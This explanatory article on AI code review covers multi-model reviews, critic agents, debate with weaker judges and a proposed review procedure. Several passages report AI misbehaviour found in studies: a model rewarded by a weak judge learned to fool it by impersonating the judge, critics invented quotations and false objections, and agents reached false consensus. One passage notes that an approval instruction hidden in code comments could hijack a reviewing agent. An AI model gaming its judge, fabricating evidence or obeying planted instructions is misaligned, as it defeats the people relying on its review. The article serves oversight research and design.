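Reviewers also miss bugs, and the quality of their comments is a poor guide to how many they miss. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Each change in the test had one known defect, so the tool may also have found defects that weren't known.

Combining several reviews finds more defects than relying on one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work on 1,000 pull requests in which combining reviews raised F1 by up to 44%. F1 reflects both the share of reports that are correct and the share of defects that are found. The reviews could all come from one model, but different models may find different defects.

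*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. The test material was 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and, according to the records, planted five errors in each. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85. This does not prove that using different models caused the improvement, because GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude when each worked alone, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

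The comparison may also have undercounted Claude's correct findings. A program matched each review to the planted errors partly by shared words, but the errors were described in Korean and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Song could not verify that the saved Claude reviews were unedited model output.

When the same model reviewed the code again in the same session, its F1 was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. This was the only significant difference between fresh Claude reviews and any other single type of review, and it suggests that a second reviewer needs at least a fresh session.

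### A critic for the reviewer

More reviews also bring more false alarms, and someone has to sort them out. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, give this job to a critic, an agent that challenges the review rather than the code. Their procedure has three agents and works as follows:

1. The author writes the code and keeps a log of its changes.
2. The reviewer inspects the code and writes a review.
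3. The critic checks whether each problem in the review is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. If they disagree, the reviewer responds with a revised review and the critic checks it again, for up to five rounds. The code stays unchanged throughout.
5. If they agree at once that the code has no flaws, the procedure accepts it. Otherwise the author edits the code, and a new review begins.

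Keeping the code unchanged during the argument means both agents always discuss the same version. It also prevents an early, mistaken objection from damaging a working program before the critic has examined it.

Qiu and Gill first tested the procedure on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They compared it with simpler arrangements and with MARS, in which three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent combines their verdicts.

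| Method | Agents | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Author criticises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Ordinary review made no difference here, whether with one reviewer or two. Adversarial Review did best, but it beat MARS by about five problems, four of them hard. MARS and Adversarial Review can also send the code through more than one round of review, while the simpler methods allow only one revision, so some of the improvement may come from repeated revision rather than from the critic.

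### Agreement without evidence

The same procedure did badly when the task was to write a review. Qiu and Gill used 100 real pull requests from a benchmark called SWE-PRBench, and a GPT-5.2 judge compared each method's comments with those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review had an F1 of .457, compared with .495 for a single reviewer, .501 for MARS and .503 for two independent reviewers.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic, which was supposed to filter out weak objections, agreed with every point and added a speculation of its own. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge classed three of the five comments as fabricated.

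In the other case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected. Qiu and Gill checked the objection by hand and found it was right. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic gave way, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, caught the bug.

Qiu and Gill use the term false consensus for cases like this, where the agents agree but no evidence has settled the point. In the voucher dispute, the critic might correctly say that the total can go below zero, and the reviewer might reply that another part of the program handles it. If the critic accepts this without asking where, both agents approve code that can still produce a negative total. Anyone who reads only the final verdict will think two agents checked the code independently.

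Among people, an appointed devil's advocate tends to be less effective than someone who sincerely disagrees. Here the critic had found a real bug and had a good case, so its role was not the main difficulty. The procedure could finish early only if the two agents agreed, and the original instructions did not require the reviewer to support its reply.

### Making each side cite code

The remedy was a change of wording. The original critic could only agree or disagree. In the revised version, every reported problem needs concrete evidence, and the critic has to choose one of three responses:

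- **Agreement.** The reviewer keeps the review as it is.
- **Disagreement with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts the reviewer's claim, and the reviewer revises the claim accordingly.
- **Disagreement from concern.** The critic has an objection but no code that contradicts the claim. The reviewer must then find code that confirms the bug and keep the claim, or find code that refutes it and drop the claim.

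Under these rules, neither the reviewer nor the critic can settle a disagreement by sounding confident. If the critic doubts that the voucher total can go negative, the reviewer has to point to the line that subtracts the second voucher without checking the result. The critic can also raise a doubt without claiming to have proof. With these instructions, F1 rose from .457 to .533, the highest of any method compared.

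That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qiu and Gill tested the rewritten instructions on the same 100 pull requests where they had found the failures they were trying to prevent. They made only one revision, which limits how closely they could have fitted it to these cases, but a fair test would use pull requests they hadn't drawn on for the rewrite. The lead over two independent reviewers was also only .03.

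The comparison is also uneven because only the revised instructions told the agents to support every reported problem with evidence. A single reviewer who had to cite code for each comment might have improved as much without a critic. The revised instructions also introduced the evidence requirement and the three kinds of response together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

The score measures how closely the comments match what human reviewers wrote, so a method can lose points for reporting a real bug that those reviewers missed and gain points for repeating a minor complaint they made. On these 100 cases, a change of wording was enough to turn the worst method into the best. This is not strong evidence that reviewer and critic agents generally write better reviews than independent reviewers do.

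*CIVER* (2026) checks review comments by changing the program and observing whether each comment still applies. If the complaint is about a negative total, a repair that prevents negative totals should resolve it, while an unrelated edit should not. This allows a reviewer's claim to be checked against something other than another agent's opinion.

### Repairing real software

Qiu and Gill's largest test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to find the cause in a large codebase and write a change that passes hidden tests. The researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a written description of the procedure and let it decide when to call the reviewer and critic. It resolved 75.2% of the issues with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with no review procedure.

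Adversarial Review resolved 18 more issues than the agent working without it. The totals do not show how many issues were resolved only with the review and how many only without it, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is chance. Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens. A team could instead use those tokens for several independent attempts and select one by running tests, but Qiu and Gill did not evaluate that alternative.

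In one case, the critic led the author to the cause of a bug in the charting library matplotlib. Clearing a chart also erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The other two methods produced patches of 45 and 50 lines to restore the settings afterwards, and both failed. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it. The author then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that stopped the program from erasing the settings, and it passed.

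In another case, the argument caused a simple change to fail. The task, from an issue in the astronomy library astropy, was to add one option for writing tables. Without review, the agent added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this question was outside the request. The author then added a new reading function, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. Requiring every objection to cite code might not have prevented this, because a reviewer can cite real code and still ask for something the task does not need.

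## Who should decide when AI reviewers disagree?

When two AI reviewers still disagree about the voucher change, the team can run a test, count the verdicts of several reviewers, have another model judge the arguments, or ask a person.

| Decider | What it takes in | What it can settle | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The program's behavior on chosen inputs | Whether the program gives the expected result on those inputs | The expected result is wrong, or the inputs miss the fault |
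| Vote | Several verdicts, without the reasons | Which verdict is most common | Most voters share a mistake |
| AI judge | The request, the code and the arguments | Questions it can answer by checking the arguments against the code | It accepts claims unchecked, or favours a long or confident argument |
| Person | The same material, plus knowledge of the project | Also what the project needs and which design it should live with | Standards vary, time is short, or the author's identity counts for more than the code |

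### What a test can settle

The best way to settle the negative total is to test a fifteen-pound order with two ten-pound vouchers, because no reviewer's confidence can change the result. But whoever writes the test has to decide what the total should be, and if the request doesn't say what happens to the unused five pounds, they have to guess. An agent that misreads the request can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the code will then pass.

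Even professionally assembled tests have such faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks in which models change real software and hidden tests grade the result. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had picked out, so they may have missed faults in the rest. The audit found four main kinds of fault. In the voucher example, they might look like this:

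- The test requires a function name that the request never mentioned, so it fails code that works.
- The test expects the shop to refund the unused five pounds, which nobody could have guessed from the request.
- The test tries only one voucher at a time, so it passes code that can't combine two.
- The request tells the programmer to reject a second voucher, but the test expects the program to accept it.

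Most of these faults make a test reject good code. A test with too few inputs accepts bad code, which is more dangerous if the team merges whatever passes.

Arguments between reviewers can expose a bad test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) ran debates on another programming benchmark, found tasks whose tests did not match their descriptions, and used these findings to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

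### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

As in disputes between people, tests can't settle questions of readability or design, such as whether the voucher rules belong in the checkout code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, suggests how much this matters. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

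The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as poor style.

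The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. Later models may write code that maintainers like better, so the gap between passing a test and satisfying a maintainer may be smaller now.

### How people decide

A person can decide whether the shop wants to maintain a second discount system, but another person may decide differently. In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected some changes that their own projects had once accepted. They were looking at old issues without the usual automated checks, which may explain some of the difference.

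People also consider who submitted the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes dominated the outcome, for both human and AI-written changes. A contributor's record can be good evidence, but it can't show whether this particular total goes negative. Raskin and colleagues found that, for some pull requests labelled as slop, the only reason maintainers gave was that the code looked AI-generated. Other maintainers refused AI contributions on principle. A project may choose such a policy, but it doesn't settle the reviewers' technical dispute.

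Sometimes the person deciding mostly follows the automated checks. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written pull requests that affected build code, the instructions for assembling a program. Developers merged 61% of them, usually without changes and as soon as the checks passed. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes meant to tidy up existing code. Many of these changes triggered new warnings from a code-checking program, though they often removed old ones too. Some introduced security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

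*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI-written pull requests that had no comments. Accepted and rejected ones had very similar effects on the code's complexity, quality and number of vulnerabilities. Developers may have chosen between them based on usefulness, which the tools could not measure.

When surveyed, developers describe a stricter standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents gave more weight to independent reasoning about an AI-written change than to tests or explanations. They were also more likely to withhold approval of such a change if they were still unsure. These are self-reports, and the merge records suggest that developers don't always follow this standard.

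### Debate before a weaker judge

People can't read everything that AI reviewers write, so a team may want a model to judge some disputes. The judge may be less capable than the agents it judges, especially if it is a cheaper or older model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for a weaker judge, in this case a human, to supervise stronger systems. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. Each agent is therefore trying to convince the judge, whereas agents in multi-agent debate try to reach an answer together.

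The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one agent claims that no combination of vouchers can produce a negative total. The judge can't check every combination, but the opponent needs to find only one order with a negative total, and the judge can check that order. If the first agent replies that the shop doesn't allow that combination, the agents then argue about the rule on combinations. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to decide. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a novice can't tell which opening move is best but can count the score after two experts finish a game.

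They also give a mathematical version. Let *H* be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If one agent offers an answer *x* for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true?", a class called NP. If two agents alternate, the question becomes

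∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

The first agent needs a statement that leaves it a working response to whatever the opponent replies, and so on through the debate. If the debate has a polynomial number of turns and both agents debate perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. One agent states how many primes are below about a million, and how many fall in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The first agent then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never has to count the primes, but the method works only if the opponent can always tell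 which half is wrong.

An AI reviewer may not be able to pinpoint the error in a real argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes obfuscated arguments, in which an honest opponent can only guess where the false step is. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One agent breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the exact error.

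### From hidden stories to visible code

The first large experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater argued for one of two answers, and a tool checked whether its quotations were genuine. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate and 48% without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. With a single adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, AI judges answered 54% correctly and human judges 78%.

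In code review, the judge can usually read the code. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including several in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. Debate still beat a single adviser, but on those tasks it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from useful quotations.

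Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming contests and logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, a second copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with the same procedure without a critic. They scored the judge by averaging its F1 for correct and incorrect solutions.

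| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, so on code the critic clearly helped only one pair. That pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the judge mostly became better at rejecting wrong solutions.

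Elasky and colleagues found that the judge-critic pairs that gained were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. This explanation is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs, and general ability could account for some of the pattern.

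The judges did about as well after reading only the critic's opening statement as after reading the rebuttals too. A second adviser arguing for the solution was no substitute for the critic, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more text.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides on little-known scientific and technological topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

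They also tried panels of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel reliably improved the accuracy of AI judges. When AI judges of the same kind discussed their verdicts, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority. On mixed panels, those in a wrong minority gave up their answer more often. Adding more judges of the same kind is therefore poor protection against a shared mistake.

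### Can a persuasive debater win with a wrong answer?

The main objection to debate is that it rewards whatever convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues raised it themselves, pointing out that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested using several judges, choosing better ones, or training them, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough.

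One reply is that an opponent arguing for the truth can be persuasive too, and has better arguments available. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, so judges became more accurate. When a lone adviser was made more persuasive, judges became less accurate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when debaters were stronger, but the effect was small.

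Judges can still be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical tactics: extra length, technical jargon, faulty logic, or fixing an idea in the reader's mind early. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong, though none of the four had a significant effect on its own. The effect may be smaller in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI model, and the other side never used a tactic in return.

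A stricter test is to train models to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose.

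The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy did not collapse afterwards. This is the best reply to the objection so far, but it comes from mathematics, where an argument leads to one checkable answer, and it required a strict limit on the length of criticism. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections.

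### What sways an AI judge

The clearest bias in the 2026 training experiment was toward longer objections. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Under such a limit, a reviewer with a real but complicated objection to the voucher change could lose.

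A confident tone can also sway the judge. With the longest limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics. Rebuttals may therefore help when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to bluff, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained debaters.

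The order in which a judge reads the reviewers' arguments can also affect the verdict. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than when answering alone. They suggest randomising the order. This stops the bias from favouring one side across many disputes, but a single verdict may still depend on which reviewer the judge reads first. Khan and colleagues had each judge read every debate in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements.

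The evidence that judges favour their own model's text is older. Elasky and colleagues cite 2023 research by Lianmin Zheng and others that identified this bias, along with biases for length and position. In 2024, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested. Kenton and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that the judges preferred their own family of models.

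### Disagreements that never reach the decider

Whoever decides needs to know that a disagreement exists. In many AI systems, a lead agent divides the reading among workers and sees only their reports. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens to contradictions in such a system. The researchers planted 73 numerical conflicts in collections of legal documents, for example by giving different figures for a company's revenue in different documents, and then had agents write a report on anything suspicious.

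GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task in three ways. In the first, a single agent chose what to read and did all the reading. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and could also use workers. In the third, the lead had to leave all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents. Spending was about the same in each case.

| Share of planted conflicts | Single agent | Optional workers | Mandatory workers |
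|---|---|---|---|
| Agents found both conflicting claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both claims reached the agent in charge | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report identified the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Mandatory workers found the most evidence, but their reports included both claims for only 35.2% of the contradictory pairs they had found. A worker that reads one revenue figure has no reason to suspect it when the contradictory figure is in another worker's documents, and it can write an accurate summary that leaves the figure out. The lead then has nothing to compare, so the conflict goes unnoticed and unresolved.

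The same could happen with the voucher change. One agent reads the discount code, which relies on the checkout to stop negative totals, while another reads the checkout code, which relies on the discount code to stop them. If both report that their file looks correct without mentioning that assumption, the judge receives two approvals and has no dispute to settle.

The lead often missed conflicts even when it received both claims. It identified 72.2% of them in the final report when one contributor supplied both claims, but only 17.1% (6 of 35) when the claims came from different contributors. Some of this difference may arise because a contributor that sees both claims can point out the contradiction itself, and because conflicts between distant documents may be harder to recognise.

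The experiment used legal documents and planted numbers, so the rates may differ for code. The mandatory arrangement also combined three restrictions: the lead had to delegate, the workers had separate documents, and the lead could not read the originals. The results don't show which restriction hurt performance most. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting workers read some of the same documents and letting the lead consult the sources. The lead could consult them in the optional arrangement, which detected the most conflicts with all three models.

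## What would a review procedure for AI systems built on this evidence look like?

Companies already run AI reviewers on a large scale. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than a fifth of code reviews on the site. Vendors' technical pages are partly advertising, but they explain how the tools work.

### How the tools in use work

Anthropic's *Code Review* runs several agents on a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A separate step checks each suspected fault against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The tool then combines duplicates, ranks the findings and attaches each one to a line. It sorts them into bugs to fix before merging, minor points ("nits") and bugs that were there before the change. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper version that reports a fault only after an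 independent check has reproduced it.

OpenAI uses one specially trained reviewer, which can search the whole repository and run code. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first had its AI reviewer make eight parallel passes, each with the changes in a different order, according to Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot*. The reviewer discarded any bug that only one pass had found and sent the rest to a second model for checking. Cursor later replaced this process with a single agent that decides what to read, and Kaplan reports that this switch brought the largest gains. None of these makers describes a debate between reviewers.

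The error rates that companies publish for their AI reviewers are hard to compare. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, used a language model to judge whether authors had addressed each comment before merging, and reports that they addressed 78% of comments from Cursor's tool, 47% from Copilot and 45% from OpenAI's Codex. This is Cursor's own comparison, and it treats every unaddressed comment as a false alarm, though an author may leave a real bug for later. Cynthia and colleagues counted the comments that developers marked as resolved, and ranked Copilot ahead of Cursor.

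These figures also leave out the faults that reviewers miss. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months, and had ten models search the older code for them. The best model found 20.8% of the bugs. A panel of models confirmed about 85% of a sample of the agents' reports as real, but most of the reports did not match bugs the maintainers had fixed. Agents were more likely to report wrong arithmetic, and less likely to notice that a program failed to handle an input it should accept.

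### An example, and two separate reviews

The procedure below combines parts that researchers have mostly tested separately, and nobody has tested the whole. The example is a function that calculates how many pages a website needs to display a list. It takes the number of items (`total`) and the number per page (`size`), and returns `total // size`. The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so 100 items at 20 per page correctly give 5 pages, but 101 items also give 5 when they need 6. Agents find this kind of arithmetic error easily, so the example is a favourable case for the procedure.

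Two agents review the function without seeing each other's comments or the conversation in which the author wrote it. Each receives the original request and can read the whole program. One reports that the function loses the last page when that page is partly full. The other reports that `size` may be zero, which would crash the program.

The human evidence for this step comes from the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups made better choices when members started with different preferences. For AI systems, *SWR-Bench* (2025) merged ten separate reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The merged review found 30% of the known problems, more than twice as many as a standard review. The published scores imply that only about 17% of the comments were correct in either the merged or the standard review, so separate reviews find more problems but don't filter out false alarms.

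The reviewers could be copies of one model, but *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model may miss the same faults when reviewing code that it tends to introduce when writing it. Paina and colleagues found that, within a given type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A different model is worth adding if it finds enough real faults on its own.

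### Objections that someone can check

For each objection, the reviewer has to name a line, an input on which that line fails, and the result it should have given. The first reviewer names the line with the division, gives an input of 101 items and a page size of 20, and expects 6 pages instead of 5. The second reviewer names the same line but gives a page size of zero.

Programmers rate specific comments as more useful than vague ones, and models wrote better reviews when Qiu and Gill required them to cite code. The evidence for requiring a failing input is weaker. Jin and Chen noticed that many mistaken rejections gave no such input, but nobody has tested whether requiring one prevents mistaken rejections. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), Codex reviewed code written by Claude and had to give a concrete failure scenario for each problem. Codex found real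 problems, but this was a single project with no comparison.

The input also has to be one that can occur. Paina and colleagues told the models judging bug reports to demonstrate each bug with an input a real user could supply. The objection about zero doesn't yet meet that standard, because the reviewer hasn't shown how a zero could reach the function.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a different filter, used at the company GA technologies. Reviewers there keep an issue only if it could cause a fault or future maintenance work, affects others who write similar code, and rests on grounds that would persuade the developer. The last condition is risky because a persuasive objection can still be wrong.

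A reviewer can't demonstrate a readability problem with an input that makes the code fail, so readability complaints can go in a separate list that doesn't block the change. Anthropic suggests a limit of five such complaints per review.

### A fix or contrary code

The author must answer each objection by changing the code or by citing code that contradicts the objection. To fix the lost page, the author proposes `(total + size - 1) // size`, which rounds up. To answer the objection about a page size of zero, it cites a check elsewhere in the program that rejects any page size below 1. The second reviewer then looks at whether every call to the function passes through that check. If a nightly export, for example, calls the function directly, the objection stands.

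Without this rule, the author might change the zero just because a reviewer mentioned it. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, agents often damaged correct work when someone falsely blamed that work for a fault. Changing the zero to a one would stop the crash but hide the mistake that produced the zero. The instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tell an agent to reject fixes like this, which merely force a value into range.

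The closest equivalent among people is that most interviewed developers wanted reasons with their criticism. The AI evidence is also indirect. Qiu and Gill required a reviewer and a critic to cite code to each other, but the code's author took no part in the argument, so extending the rule to the author is an analogy.

Reviewers should not be able to edit the code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), four agents could only read the code, and a separate agent then made all the changes in one pass. This guards against the rewrites that broke working programs when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code. Xiang and colleagues also suggest having the reviewer decide whether the code needs any change before proposing one, though they did not test this.

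### A test, where one is possible

Whoever writes the test should work out the right answer from the request before running anything. Five full pages hold 100 items, so the 101st needs a sixth page. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* warns that wrong changes most often survive when an agent copies the expected answer from the code's current output. Here, that would produce a test that requires 5 pages, so the buggy code would pass and a correct fix would fail.

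The test runs on the original code first, to confirm the fault, and then on the fix. A single input isn't enough, as another possible fix shows:

| Items, at 20 per page | Pages needed | `total // size` | `total // size + 1` | `(total + size - 1) // size` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 101 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 120 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0 | not specified | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the original result passes the test with 101 items, but it adds an empty page whenever the items fill their pages exactly. An agent that tested only the reported input would have missed this new bug.

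This step has the most direct evidence from AI systems. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, test results also stopped an untrained critic from breaking working programs. The human evidence is only suggestive. Programmers seem to quarrel most about readability, which no test can settle, but nobody has compared similar disputes with and without a test.

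### The decision and the record

The test resolves the question about the lost page, and the cited check resolves the one about the zero. Neither resolves the question in the table of whether an empty list should have no pages or one page with a message that there are no results. The request doesn't specify this, so a person who knows the website has to choose.

That person should see the objections, replies and test results, but not the agents' titles. Titles changed agents' verdicts in several experiments, and people also give weight to who submitted a change. Hiding titles in AI code review extends those findings, and nobody has tested it.

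Teams differ in how much they let a reviewing agent decide. Anthropic's tool never approves or blocks a change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. Limiting the files is sensible partly because an attacker could hide an instruction to approve in a comment or a variable name, a risk that *The End of Code Review* acknowledges even though it argues that agents can replace human inspection. To catch ordinary mistakes, it recommends that several independent agents agree before a merge, but the OpenSSL case shows that agreement alone can guarantee little.

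The record has one entry for each objection:

- **Lost page.** Fixed. The team keeps the tests for 100, 101 and 120 items.
- **Size of zero.** Rejected because of the existing check. A new call that bypasses the check would reopen it.
- **Empty list.** Unresolved until someone responsible for the website decides.

GitHub (2026) lets developers close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". "Won't fix" is useful because it distinguishes a valid objection that the team chose not to act on from a false one.

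Programmers who were interviewed wrote down their conventions to avoid quarrels, and agents in Mao and colleagues' experiment were less likely to damage work that came with saved evidence. Both findings suggest that a written record would help the next AI reviewer, but no experiment has compared reviewers with and without one.

### When to stop

A review can end when every objection has been fixed, answered with a citation or listed as unresolved. Argument over a single objection should stop sooner if a round adds no new line of code, input or test result. Two exchanges per objection is a reasonable limit, though the pagination dispute needs only one, and after that the objection goes to whoever decides.

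At Google, code authors were more often frustrated when a review took many rounds. For AI systems, Qiu and Gill capped exchanges at five rounds and MARS capped review at two. Neither tested other limits, so choosing two is a judgement call.

The author's fixes need reviewing too, since the second review in the software-catalogue project found further problems. But that review can be narrower. Anthropic suggests reporting only serious bugs after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of review over style. Cursor (2026) also skips a pull request if its reviewer has already examined exactly the same changes.

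### Which human advice still applies

Much of the usual advice to human reviewers is meant to protect the author's feelings or spread knowledge through the team, so not all of it applies when AI systems critique each other.

| Advice | Between machines | When people read the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Praise first | Drop | Briefly mention something the author did well |
| Soften criticism | Change to neutral wording with a stated level of confidence | Avoid remarks about the person |
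| Rotate reviewers | Change to a fresh session, and a different model if it finds more | Rotate, so that several people know the code |
| Explain reasons | Keep, in the form of code and inputs | Also explain why the problem matters |
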